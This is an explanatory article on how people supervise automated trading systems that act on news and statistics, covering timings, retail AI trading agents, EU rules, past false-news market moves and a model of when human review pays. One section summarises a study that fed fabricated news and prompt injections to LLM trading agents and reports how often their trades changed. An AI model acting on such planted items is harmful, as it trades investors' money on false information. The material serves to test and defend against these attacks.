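# Human oversight of automated trading systems that read news and economic statistics

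## How news-trading systems work and where people supervise them

A news-trading system is software that turns news text or published statistics into orders to buy or sell securities, with or without a person approving them. Banks, hedge funds and specialised trading firms use these systems to trade on company announcements, inflation and employment figures, central bank decisions and politicians' posts. Since 2026 some private investors have had them too. Their attraction is speed, since prices adjust to important news within seconds or minutes and whoever trades first gets close to the old price. That speed also makes them hard to supervise, because an order can reach the market before anyone at the firm has read the text that caused it.

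Human oversight of a news-trading system means that an identifiable person can refuse, reduce, stop or correct what the software does. How much that person can achieve depends on where in the process they can intervene and how long each step takes.

### From publication to trade

For example, a fictional company might release the headline "Norvane Pumps raises 2026 profit forecast to €48 million" through a newswire at 7 a.m. A statistics office would release an inflation figure the same way, at a second it announces in advance. Subscribers receive the text through a feed. Many professional subscribers buy machine-readable news, a feed tagged by company, topic, time, tone and novelty so that software can act on it directly.

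The software next identifies what the item is about. It matches "Norvane Pumps" to one listed share on one exchange, or a statistic to a series, a month and a unit. It then expresses the item's meaning as a number or a label and converts that into a signal that gives the action (buy, sell or do nothing) and its strength. A sizing rule sets the size of the order based on the signal, the cash available, the shares already in the portfolio and the firm's limits. Suppose the result is an order for 4,000 shares at about €20 each, or €80,000 in all, known as the parent order. Execution software splits it into smaller child orders, say twenty of 200 shares each, to avoid pushing the price.

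Firms rarely publish their timings, so the table gives only orders of magnitude for a competently built system. Individual systems differ a good deal.

| Step | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Release and feed | Milliseconds on a direct feed; seconds by web page or phone notification |
| Identifying the company or statistic | Under a millisecond with tags; up to tens of milliseconds from free text |
| Extracting the meaning | Microseconds for a number in a fixed field; milliseconds to a fraction of a second for a scoring model; one to tens of seconds for a single call to a large language model |
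| Signal and sizing | Under a millisecond, unless a language model does this as well |
| Execution | First order: under a millisecond from a server beside the exchange, up to about a second through a retail broker. Whole parent order: seconds to hours |

A person needs several seconds to read a headline and much longer to check it. If a system reacts to news in a millisecond, waiting for human approval may make the trade pointless. An extra ten seconds for a person to look matters much less when the system already spends twenty seconds reading.

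### Three kinds of reader

Systems differ most in the extraction step, and the Norvane headline shows how much this difference matters. The numbers that follow are invented.

The oldest and fastest design is a rule that compares a published figure with the consensus, which is the median or average of forecasts that a data vendor collects before publication. The rule calculates the surprise by subtracting the consensus from the published figure and dividing by the standard deviation of past differences between the two. If the consensus is €54 million, the published figure is €48 million and the standard deviation is €4 million, the surprise is (48 − 54) / 4 = −1.5. A system set to sell below −1 would then sell. The calculation ignores the wording of the news, such as the word "raises".

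A scoring model is a statistical model that uses the words of each item to rate its relevance (whether Norvane is the subject or is only mentioned), tone (how favourable the language is) and novelty (whether the feed has already carried the story). For this headline it might return a relevance of 0.97, a tone of +0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1, and a novelty of 1.0, since nothing similar has appeared that day. A trading rule that requires high relevance, high novelty and a tone above +0.5 then buys. The model does not take into account what analysts expected.

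Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take in free text and propose the trade itself. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe the general form of an LLM trading agent as a function

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl).

The input m is a snapshot of market data: opening, high, low and closing prices, volume, and indicators computed from them. The text x combines news, social media posts, company fundamentals and sometimes analyst commentary. The agent outputs an action α (buy, sell or hold), a whole number of shares q, and two exit prices: tp, at which it takes its profit, and sl, the stop-loss, at which it closes the position to limit its loss. The agent therefore handles extraction, signal and part of the sizing in one step.

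Given the Norvane headline, such an agent may well propose selling 4,000 shares if the operator has put the €54 million consensus into x, and explain that the new forecast still falls short. If x holds only the headline and recent prices, the agent may propose buying 4,000 shares with exits at €21.50 and €19.20, and give an equally fluent reason. The same nine words can therefore lead the rule to sell, the scoring model to buy, and the LLM to do either, depending on what else the operator supplied. The person checking these systems needs to see the consensus figure behind the rule, the original text beside the scores, and the complete input to the LLM. Firms also combine the designs, for instance by using a scoring model to filter the feed and an LLM to process the few items that remain.

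LLM agents vary widely in speed. Wang and Saxena's test agent is 130 lines of Python around one call to GPT-4o-mini, and it makes one decision per trading day. They chose a single call because designs that use several model calls for analysis and debate take minutes per decision, and by then the advantage of having the news has faded. In their introduction, they also mention agents that reason "in milliseconds". That speed fits a rule or a small scoring model better than an LLM that has to write out its answer.

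### A feed that sells milliseconds

Companies now sell faster delivery as a product in its own right. On July 16, 2026, for example, Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns the social network Truth Social, announced Truth API, a paid data feed of posts. Axios' *Truth Social to license its data to Wall Street* (2026) cites the company's interim chief executive, Kevin McGurn, as saying that customers would get posts from the ten top trending accounts, including President Trump's, in real time. The company's press release advertised "the Fastest Access" to the network's most influential accounts, according to a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats asking the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the service. TechRepublic reports that subscribers get structured, machine-readable posts around the clock and an archive back to 2022.

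The feed went live on August 1. A source told Axios that the ten accounts cost between $60,000 and $100,000 a month (*Wall Street finds new edge behind Trump's presidential paywall*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company had more than ten customers by mid-August, most of them high-frequency trading firms.

Accounts differ on what these customers buy. Fortune describes access milliseconds before the wider audience can see a post. A company spokesperson made a weaker claim to Sophia and Ahmed, in *Trump’s Truth Social users will be able to pay for faster access*, that delivery is significantly faster than an ordinary push notification. In Michigan Public's *For sale* (2026), another spokeswoman insists that the data are "publicly available" and that the feed is only the fastest way to take them in. If the post is not yet public when the order goes out, there is no second source to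 check it against. A person would not notice the gap, which closes long before anyone could open the page, but a program that waits to check the public version gives up the head start the firm has paid for.

Software was trading on these posts before the feed existed, although the company's marketing suggests otherwise. Techdirt's *High frequency trading stories* quotes the company's claim that interested firms had relied on "manual monitoring". But TechRepublic reports that the company also told the press the feed would make it harder for third parties to keep scraping the site, which means using a program to copy its posts. The feed delivers posts quickly, but the subscriber's software must still interpret them, for example by working out which companies' shares are relevant to a sentence about tariffs.

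### Trading agents for private investors

At the slow end of the market, brokers began letting ordinary customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026. These agents are LLMs that can take actions using outside tools. They usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI programs to other services.

The American retail broker Robinhood launched its version of agentic trading on May 27. According to Robinhood (2026), customers connect an outside agent to a separate account that they fund, and the agent can spend only the money in that account. At first, agents could trade only shares. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests instructions such as searching news and industry reports for little-known companies in the AI supply chain. It also warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to, and it holds the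 customer responsible for the result. Some of these agents are therefore news-trading systems in the full sense, while others only rebalance a portfolio or buy when a price falls by two percent.

On September 29 Robinhood put agents inside its own app. Customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). The "millions" are the people who can use the product, and far fewer have taken it up. In its second-quarter results, published in late July, Robinhood (2026) counted nearly 100,000 agentic accounts holding just over $100 million, or roughly $1,000 each. By then customers could also trade options and cryptocurrency through them. Robinhood's September announcement (2026) said that over 150,000 customers had opened such accounts, which is about half of one percent of the 28.7 million funded customers it reported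 for the end of that month (Robinhood, 2026). Some of these customers may not use their accounts, and none of the figures separates agents that trade on news from the rest.

In the built-in version, the customer reviews each trade by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Customers can turn this review off, according to *“美国散户大本营”Robinhood 推出 AI 智能体工具* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article also reports that Robinhood has not yet compared the returns of customers with agentic accounts to those of other customers. The September announcement describes agents that trade around the clock, but the product page lists continuous and scheduled running as "coming soon".

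Interactive Brokers was more cautious. On June 1, it connected its accounts to Claude and had the AI write instructions into a separate tab, where the client reviews each one and decides whether to submit it as an order (Interactive Brokers, 2026). On July 28, it extended the connection to nearly any tool that supports MCP and kept the approval step "in this release", which leaves room for a later change (Interactive Brokers, 2026). The step applies only to the AI connection, and the broker has long offered interfaces on which active clients build their own trading programs.

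### Four places where a person can stand

A firm or an investor can have a person supervise trading before the trade, during a short delay, while the system is running, or after the event.

Approval before the trade gives the most control. The system holds each proposed order until a reviewer releases, reduces or rejects it. Interactive Brokers' instruction tab works this way, and so does Robinhood's default setting. A bad order that the reviewer recognises never reaches the market, and no order goes out while the reviewer is away. But the reviewer can only catch errors that are visible on the screen. A ticket that reads "buy 4,000 Norvane" doesn't show that the software lacked the consensus forecast. The price also moves during the wait, so a correct trade may come too late or at a price that no longer makes sense.

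With a veto, the system shows the reviewer an order and sends it after, say, twenty seconds unless the reviewer objects. This lets trading continue without waiting for approval, and the reviewer can stop an obvious mistake such as the wrong company or an absurd quantity. It offers little protection against a plausible false report that takes five minutes to check. If the reviewer is away, orders go out unchecked after the delay. Twenty seconds is also too long for a trade whose value disappears within a second.

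A person who watches the system live and can stop it cannot prevent the first order. How much of the trade they can stop depends on how the system executes it. If the Norvane order is split into twenty equal child orders, sent one every thirty seconds, a person who stops it just after the two-minute mark has let through five of them, or 1,000 shares, and stopped the other three quarters of the trade. If the system sends all 4,000 shares at once, the person can prevent only the next trade. Wang and Saxena cite the false tweet about explosions at the White House that was sent from the Associated Press's hijacked account in April 2013. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value. Wang and Saxena argue that a supervised desk at least had those three minutes to raise the alarm. It did, but prices were falling throughout, and an alarm in the third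 minute would have come after much of the damage.

Robinhood's customers are also in this position if they turn approvals off. The app notifies them when the agent trades, shows a live record of its activity and has a button that disconnects it. Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The disconnect button is also narrower than a kill switch, which cancels open orders as well as preventing new ones. The launch announcement mentions only disconnecting the agent.

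Reviewing a trade afterward cannot undo it, though it may lead a firm to close a bad position sooner. The main use of review is to prevent repeated mistakes. For example, if a reviewer finds that the scoring model bought on six "raised" forecasts that all fell short of the consensus, the firm can change the rule before it happens again. This requires the firm to keep the text as it arrived, the time, the scores or the full LLM input, and the orders that followed. Robinhood offers a limited form of this review, in which support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did.

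A firm can combine these positions. It might let small trades in large companies run while a person watches, require approval for the rest, and review a sample of both each week. Hard blocks, which are limits that no trader can override, would apply to every trade.

### What EU law counts as algorithmic trading

In the European Union, a firm that has a person approve every order is probably still doing algorithmic trading, and so still has the testing and control duties that go with it.

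MiFID II, the directive that governs EU securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in financial instruments where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders with limited or no human intervention (Article 4(1)(39)). These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a trading venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

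A trade can count as algorithmic under EU rules even if a person approves it. The EU definition covers trading with "limited or no human intervention". In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, explained in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that a trader's authorisation does not alter the fact that an algorithm has set parameters of the order. Human involvement takes a trade out of the definition only if people determine every parameter, so a trade is still covered if an algorithm sets just one. Software that only informs a trader of an opportunity also falls outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either.

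In the Norvane example, the trade is algorithmic if an LLM proposes "sell 4,000 at €20" and a reviewer clicks "approve". It is not algorithmic if a screen shows a trader the headline and a tone score, and the trader then chooses the direction, size, price and timing and sends the order by hand. But if the same trader gives the order to a program that slices it into twenty pieces, the trade does count, because ESMA lists slicing as algorithmic trading. A tool that suggests a quantity which the trader retypes unchanged is harder to classify. The trader formally sets every parameter, but the algorithm has in effect chosen one, and ESMA's list includes signals that influence how parameters are set even where the software does not execute the trade, so a careful firm would treat using the tool as algorithmic trading.

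ESMA's (2026) briefing is a non-binding aid to national supervisors, and a court could read the directive differently. But those supervisors inspect trading firms, and ESMA observes that professional trading without any computer algorithm is now the exception. Most firms that trade on news in the EU can therefore expect the rules to apply to them, even if a person approves each trade.

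## How automated reading of news goes wrong

A news-trading system can make a bad trade because the news is false or old, or because the software has misunderstood it. Each failure leaves a different clue for a supervisor, and the table sorts the failures by clue, using invented examples about Norvane Pumps.

| Failure | Example | What a supervisor would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Old story taken as new | A profit warning from 2023 reappears on a web page without its date | The original publication date |
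| Forgery | A newswire carries a release that Norvane never sent | Norvane's own website has no such release |
| Real source misquoted | The chief executive says the board will decide in May, and a headline has her planning a sale | Her actual words |
| Publisher's own error | A news agency reports a profit below expectations when it was above them | The company's report and the consensus |
| Wrong company | The software buys Norvane Pumps on news about Norvane Foods | The full company name in the text |
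| True story misread | The software buys on the word "raises", although the new forecast falls short of the consensus | What analysts expected beforehand |

Old news can do as much damage as false news. A 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy made the airline's shares plunge when it resurfaced in 2008. The four cases below involve false or mistaken items. There is little evidence about who traded in such cases, though commentators often blame computers for the price moves.

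### Forgeries that arrived through genuine channels

On August 25, 2000, Internet Wire, a press-release distributor, sent out a forged release in the name of Emulex, a Californian maker of computer-network components. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000) alleged that Mark Jakob, a former Internet Wire employee, forged it. Jakob had bet that Emulex's shares would fall, and when they rose he faced a loss of more than $97,000. Using an alias, he emailed Internet Wire the release, which claimed that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the company would restate its profit as a loss, and that the SEC was investigating its accounts.

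Internet Wire published a false press release about Emulex at 9:30 a.m. New York time. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it, and in the next 16 minutes 2.3 million shares changed hands. The price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, erasing $2.2 billion in market value, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001). Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false. The shares closed at $105.75, and Jakob was later sentenced to 44 months in prison for the hoax.

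The forged press release had been public for 43 minutes before Emulex's shares began their steepest fall, after an established news service repeated it. Bloomberg, Dow Jones and CBS MarketWatch all carried the story, according to CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000). The release included Emulex's logo and a valid contact name and telephone number, but an Emulex executive told CNNfn that nobody from Internet Wire had called to verify it. The lack of a trading halt before the release was another clue. Some analysts pointed out that a company would normally ask Nasdaq to halt its shares before announcing such dramatic news, according to InternetNews' *Hoax Sends Tech Stocks On Wild Ride*. Nasdaq told CNNfn that it could not cancel trades made before it halted the shares, so investors who had sold near the bottom had little recourse.

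The SEC did not attribute any of the selling to software. People reading headlines could have produced a fall that took 16 minutes.

The false Associated Press (AP) tweet of April 23, 2013, moved the whole market much faster. Hackers posted it at 1:07:50 p.m., according to Fortune (2013). The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 143 points, or 1%, in about two minutes and had fully recovered by 1:18, as Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reported from FactSet data. The account was genuine, so checking the sender's name would not have exposed the forgery. The message never appeared on AP's own news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, so checking a second AP channel would have revealed that it was false.

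Many people concluded that computers had read the tweet and sold. *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015) gives the crash's speed as the reason for attributing it to algorithms. Adam Sussman, a market researcher, told the newspaper *Dawn* that people could have played only a minor role, because professional investors would have looked for confirmation from Bloomberg or Reuters before selling large amounts.

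The most specific timing evidence, however, comes from Eric Hunsader, who runs the market research firm Nanex and thought people had traded on the tweet before software did. He told Fortune that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most algorithms respond to data within milliseconds. Fifteen seconds is long enough for a person to read a dozen words and sell. Hunsader thought software had then followed the falling market. His explanation is an inference from market data, which do not show why any particular firm sold.

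A check on the news feed could have stopped software that sold because it had read the tweet, but not software that sold because prices were falling. A firm could therefore have lost money because of false news that none of its systems had read, so a supervisor needs to plan for both possibilities.

### Mistakes by real news organisations

In April 2025 a misquotation sent American share prices up. Fox News had asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. At 10:11 a.m. a post on X claimed that a pause was coming, and shares surged within minutes, according to a CNN analysis cited in Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power...* (2026). CNBC then ran a banner attributing the claim to Hassett, and Reuters repeated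 it, citing CNBC. Prices fell when the White House denied the story.

A rule requiring two reputable sources would have failed here, because CNBC and Reuters were both reputable but Reuters was repeating CNBC. A reviewer could have confirmed what Hassett said from the recording of the interview, but would have had to find the right passage while prices were moving.

Software may well have bought on the headline, but Market Realist cites no records of automated buying, so its account does not show whether software bought or how much of the rise it caused. The account mainly warns about private investors who trade on social media.

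The Nordic bank Nordea published its *Half year financial report* (2026) at 6:30 a.m. Stockholm time on July 16, 2026. When the Stockholm exchange opened at 9:00, Bloomberg sent a news flash saying that Nordea's shares had fallen 6.4% after its net profit missed expectations. Both statements were wrong, according to Dagens PS's *Felaktig nyhetsnotis sänkte Nordeas börsvärde*. The profit was just over 3% above the average forecast that Bloomberg itself had collected.

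Nordea's shares had closed at 186.15 kronor the day before. At 9:01 they fell to a low of 180.55 kronor, down 3%, cutting the bank's market value by about 19 billion kronor. Bloomberg corrected the flash at 9:09, after Nordea contacted it, and the shares ended the day up 0.8%. Realtid's *Nyhetsbyrå satte fel rubrik* cites slightly different figures from Danish media: a low of 2.75% below the previous close, a temporary loss of 17.5 billion kronor and a closing gain of 0.6%. The error may not explain the whole dip, since investors were also trading on the results for the first time that day. Bloomberg's correction still reported the shares down 0.5%.

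Software with access to live prices could have immediately checked the flash's claim that Nordea was down 6.4%, and the shares had not fallen nearly that much. The company's report had been public for two and a half hours, so a system could also have compared the profit with the consensus forecast before the market opened.

The claim that algorithms sold on the flash rests largely on comments by Lars Söderfjäll, head of equities at Ålandsbanken, who said his own bank does not use algorithmic trading. He told the Swedish news agency TT that some firms program their software to trade on flashes from Bloomberg, Reuters and others. The practice is common and the timing fits, but he did not name any firm that sold Nordea this way. It is also unclear whether software wrote the flash, because Bloomberg automates some of its flashes and did not answer TT's questions about this one.

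### Old news and bad scores across the market

Individual cases show what can go wrong, but studies of many news items give a better idea of how markets usually respond to old or wrongly scored news.

Paul Tetlock, in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (2011), measured how stale Dow Jones stories about American companies were by comparing each story's wording with the previous ten about the same company. Prices reacted less to stale stories than to fresh ones, so investors recognised at least some of the repetition. But price moves on days of stale news tended to partly reverse over the following week, which suggests that some investors had overreacted. The reversals were larger in shares that private investors traded heavily.

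In *When Can the Market Identify Old News?* (2023), Anastassia Fedyk and James Hodson compared simple reprints of old news with articles that recombine facts from several earlier stories. In an experiment, finance professionals were more likely to mistake the recombined articles for new information. Fedyk and Hodson also found that, among articles on Bloomberg's terminals, recombined articles caused larger price moves, and larger reversals afterwards, than reprints did. Reactions to old news had weakened over the years, but the gap between recombined articles and reprints had grown.

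Novelty scores can fail in the same way. Suppose a filter rejects any story that shares more than half its content with a single earlier one. A new article about Norvane takes 35% of its content from one old story, 33% from a second and 32% from a third. It passes the filter even though nothing in it is new. The supervisor should ask whether the vendor compares each story with earlier stories about the company one at a time or with all of them combined.

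In *First to "Read" the News* (2020), Bastian von Beschwitz, Donald Keim and Massimo Massa provide more direct evidence that software moves prices. They studied RavenPack, which sells machine-readable scores for news articles. RavenPack later improved its software and rescored its archive, revealing relevant articles that the earlier version had wrongly marked as less relevant. The researchers could then separate the effect of the score from the effect of the news by comparing how the market treated similar articles with correct and incorrect scores.

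When RavenPack correctly marked an article as relevant, prices and trading volume responded faster, but trading became more expensive. Inaccurate scores also moved prices slightly, and the market soon corrected them. An ordinary scoring error is therefore unlikely to cause a crash, but a firm that trades on it can still lose money by buying at the distorted price and holding the shares when the price corrects.

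### Fabricated news and LLM trading agents

These three studies used data from before private investors could connect LLM agents to their brokerage accounts. In October 2026 Wang and Saxena tested whether fabricated news could change such an agent's decisions. They tested about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, using real daily prices but placing no live orders.

In the main test, the researchers recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news and market data, then added one fabricated item and ran the agent again. An attack succeeded if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. Attacks succeeded in 62% of 3,750 runs. The researchers also repeated 150 decisions without any fabricated item, and none changed, so random variation in the model's answers does not explain the result.

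Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in the text it reads, succeeded in only 14% of runs. The agent mostly followed its original instructions, but those were to trade on news. A firm that has tested its agent only against prompt injection may therefore have missed the larger weakness, which is the agent's reliance on news.

The attacks' success rate also varied widely by stock, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, so a firm cannot test an agent on one or two stocks and assume that the result holds for the rest. In a smaller test on five stocks, the success rate fell from 70% in the agent's aggressive mode to 28% in its conservative mode. Conservative mode stopped every attack on the three stocks that the agent had planned to leave alone, but 70% of attacks on the two it had planned to buy still succeeded.

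Wang and Saxena then tried other models and other arrangements of agents. The three tests in the table used different items and stocks, so percentages can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Share of decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Five strong items on five stocks | GPT-4o-mini 65%; GPT-4o 44%; GPT-5 45% |
| Twelve strong items on three stocks, placed among ordinary headlines | GPT-4o-mini 60%; GPT-4.1-mini 70%; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%; Claude Sonnet 4.6 46% |
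| Five items on eight stocks, by arrangement of agents | Single agent 75%; chain 28%; separate analysts with an aggregator 9%; debate 74% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed none of its decisions when the researchers added the false items in a block labelled as adversarial, but it changed 46% of them when the same items appeared first in the feed as ordinary headlines. The items' position also differed between the two versions, so the label may not explain the whole gap. A firm's own tests should present false items as they would arrive in practice, because otherwise the agent may look safer than it is.

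The arrangement of agents made the largest difference. In the chain, a news analyst passed its findings to a risk evaluator and then to a trader. In the best arrangement, three agents separately assessed the company's fundamentals, its price indicators and market sentiment, and a fourth combined their assessments for the trader. The false story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but the trader usually received a more cautious summary and did not act. The debating agents exchanged views over two rounds and often came to agree on the false story. Adding agents therefore helps only if one of them checks the claim against other evidence, and the extra calls take time.

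The 9% figure does not show that this arrangement would make good decisions on real news. The researchers compared its decisions on false items with its decisions on ordinary news, when it traded only one of the eight stocks. An agent that ignored all dramatic news would score 0% on this test but would miss every genuine emergency. To check whether a system has this problem, a firm needs to run true breaking stories through it and count how many it wrongly ignores.

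The experiment has other limits. Its main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. The only frontier reasoning model tested was GPT-5, which was more than a year old when the paper appeared. Its test covered only five items on five stocks, with three repetitions. The results are good evidence that this type of agent can fail, but the percentages do not predict how often an agent built on a newer model would fail in a live market.

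Wang and Saxena also warn that many agents reading the same feed could trade in the same direction at once. This is plausible because they found that the same items misled models from several vendors, but they tested one account at a time and did not measure the effect on prices.

### Why the text cannot settle the matter

Suppose a news feed reports that Norvane's chief executive has resigned. The report could be true on one day and false on another, with exactly the same wording. A filter whose decision depends only on the text will make the same decision on both days, so it will either block the true report or let the false one through.

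Wang and Saxena argue that real and false reports, though rarely identical word for word, share the features a filter would use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 urgent reports are false. If a filter cannot distinguish the two groups and blocks 90% of the false reports, it will also block about 90% of the true ones. It would then stop 45 false reports and about 855 true ones. A more intelligent filter would do better only if the false reports differed from the true ones in a way it could detect.

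Adding more ordinary news does not solve the problem either. Wang and Saxena surrounded a fabricated item with up to 240 other headlines, and the attack still succeeded every time on the three stocks they tested. But the added headlines were general market news, and the researchers did not test what happens when genuine reports about the same company contradict the false one.

Stronger models can help when their input includes data that contradicts the false information. GPT-4o rejected all the invented price indicators in the five-stock test, apparently because they conflicted with the real market data in its input, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 20% of them. But GPT-4o still changed its decision in 93% of runs when given an invented event it had no data to check against.

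Invented events changed GPT-5's decision in 43% of runs, a clear improvement on GPT-4o. But GPT-5 accepted the invented indicators 60% of the time, while GPT-4o had rejected them all. With so few runs, these differences may not hold up in a larger test, but they give a supervisor no reason to assume that a newer model is safer against every kind of false item.

Even the small model could often recognize when news concerned another company. When Wang and Saxena gave GPT-4o-mini a false item that named a different company from the one it was trading, its decision changed only 7% of the time on average. Most of the exceptions involved Nvidia, where the rate was 32%. In some of those cases, the model may have treated news about one technology company as relevant to another, which can be reasonable. This ability would help with the Norvane Foods mistake if the model receives the original text.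 If an earlier program passes on only a score and the label "Norvane Pumps", the model cannot detect the error.

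## Deciding which trades may run without a person

Holding trades for review gives a person a chance to stop those based on false signals, but it also delays those based on accurate ones. Review is worthwhile for a particular kind of trade if the losses a reviewer would prevent are larger than the profits the firm would lose by waiting.

Waiting for someone else to expose a false report can take a long time. It took nine minutes in the Nordea case and 59 in the Emulex case. A reviewer who knows where to look can be quicker, but not as quick as the software.

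### How quickly prices absorb news

Economic statistics leave the least time for a person to review a trade. In *Rent Seeking by Low Latency Traders*, Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur (2016) studied how eighteen kinds of American economic announcement between 2008 and 2014 affected the prices of S&P 500 share index futures and a heavily traded fund that follows the same index. Prices responded within a tenth of a second, about half the time a person needs to react to a simple signal. After two seconds, the fund had made 78% of its ten-second move and the futures 84%. Prices fully reflected the news within about five seconds. The published version, *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2018), puts the first response at five milliseconds.

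The profits from this speed were modest. Trades made in the right direction in the first two seconds earned about $19,000 per announcement in the fund and $50,000 in the futures. All the fast traders shared those sums and still had to pay for commissions and data. Until July 2013, Reuters sold access to a consumer-sentiment index two seconds before its wider release. Chordia and colleagues found no extra profit from this head start, probably because the traders quoting prices were just as fast. A firm may therefore gain little by paying for a feed that is milliseconds faster.

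In *Speed, Algorithmic Trading, and Market Quality around Macroeconomic News Announcements*, Scholtus, van Dijk and Frijns (2012) simulated trades in an S&P 500 fund after 707 announcements between 2009 and 2011, comparing immediate execution with delays of up to one second. When 80% of the trades were in the right direction, a one-second delay cost 0.61 basis points per announcement (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent), or 12.64% of the strategy's return.

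This seems hard to reconcile with a market that makes most of its move in two seconds. The discrepancy is probably partly because Scholtus and colleagues defined the right direction by where the price stood a minute later, so their returns can include later price moves unrelated to the statistic. A firm that trades on the published figure should expect to keep less than 87% after a second, and very little after the thirty seconds a reviewer might need.

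Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested whether AI models could predict price moves from company news published before the American market opened. They fixed their analysis before looking at the prices for January to July 2026. Three commercial models' readings of the news correlated weakly with the move from the previous close to the opening price (a rank correlation of about 0.075, where 1 would be perfect) and showed no correlation with the move after the open.

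A firm that can trade only at the open therefore loses nothing if someone reviews the trade beforehand, but little profit may remain by then. The study covers only the large companies in the S&P 500, and the prices of smaller ones may respond to news more slowly. Two of its authors work for the company that provides the news feed they used, so the negative result runs against their commercial interest.

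*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that, for headlines in general, the price move remaining an hour after publication was not measurably above zero. This leaves a gap in the evidence between a few seconds and an hour, when most human reviews would finish. A firm can fill it by recording the price when each signal arrives, then again after ten seconds, one minute and five minutes. If a share eventually rises from €20.00 to €20.40 and stands at €20.20 when the reviewer finishes, half the gain is left.

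Complicated wording should slow the market's reaction. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) argues that, in theory, text with negations, conditions or legal qualifiers is hard to interpret even when everyone can read it. But the extra time this gives human readers may be shrinking. The International Monetary Fund's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) looks at how American share prices moved after the Federal Reserve published the minutes of its meetings. Before 2017, the move in the first 15 seconds seemed unrelated to the move after 15 minutes. Since then the two have agreed more consistently. The IMF links the change to LLMs, although models that could interpret such a document came into wide use only some years after 2017.

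The type of event matters too. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) sorted 4.57 million articles about some 3,000 American shares. After news with hard numbers, such as earnings, prices drifted in the direction of the news for weeks, compared with similar shares that had neutral news. After softer stories, such as changes of leadership, the initial price move tended to reverse. Rumours moved shares by an average of 0.36% on the day they appeared, while the next ordinary report of the same type moved them by 0.01%.

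A delay therefore harms a trade on earnings less than a trade on a rumour, but the earnings trade is not necessarily profitable. Dehkordi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, used the same news feed and found no planned strategy that reliably made money after costs.

### When a review pays for itself

A firm can combine these considerations in one calculation. Let N be the size of the order and p the chance that its signal is false. A true signal gains g and a false one loses L, both as shares of N. If the firm lets the trade run automatically, its average profit is

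N[(1 − p)·g − p·L].

A reviewer changes both parts. The reviewer catches a share d of the false signals, so only 1 − d of them still cause a loss. But the reviewer also wrongly rejects a share f of the true ones, and only a share r of the gain is left on the rest after the delay. If each review costs c, the average profit with review is

N[(1 − p)·(1 − f)·r·g − p·(1 − d)·L] − c.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that review pays when

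N[p·d·L − (1 − p)·g·(1 − (1 − f)·r)] > c.

The term p·d·L is the loss that review prevents, and the term after the minus sign is the profit it gives up.

Suppose the order is $2 million, a true signal gains 0.4% and a false one loses 8%. The reviewer catches 80% of false signals and rejects 5% of true ones. Each review costs $20, and the delay halves the gain from a true signal. These figures are illustrative, and a firm would need to substitute its own.

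The trade earns more on average when it runs automatically if fewer than about 3.2% of signals are false, and more with review if the share is higher. If 1% are false, it earns an average of $6,320 automatically and $3,422 with review. If 5% are false, it loses an average of $400 automatically but earns $1,990 with review.

The table shows how this break-even point moves when one input changes and the others stay the same. A lower figure favours review.

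| Input | Example | Break-even p if halved | Break-even p if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if false, L | 8% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Gain if true, g | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| False signals caught, d | 80% | 6.2% | 2.6% (at the maximum of 100%) |
| Gain left after the delay, r | 50% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| True signals rejected, f | 5% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Cost of a review, c | $20 | 3.2% | 3.2% |

For an order this large, the reviewer's pay matters far less than the sizes of the gain and the loss and the reviewer's speed and skill. For small orders, the cost of the review matters most. On a $1,000 order, roughly the size of an average Robinhood agentic account, a true signal would gain $4. An investor who values the time for a review at $20 would do better to let such a trade run without review or not make it.

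The firm can also choose not to trade, which earns zero. In the $2 million example, reviewed trades lose money on average once more than about 10.6% of signals are false, because the reviewer still misses a fifth of the false signals. The firm should run the trade without review when p is below 3.2%, review it when p is between 3.2% and 10.6%, and not trade when p is higher.

The middle range disappears if the delay leaves less than about 21% of the gain. This is usually the case for a firm trading on economic statistics, so its choice is between running the trade without a person and not trading. Chordia and colleagues measured a return of about 0.02% on fast trades in index futures. If a false figure caused a 1% loss, about as much as the Dow fell after the AP tweet, the trade would be worth running only if fewer than 2% of signals were false.

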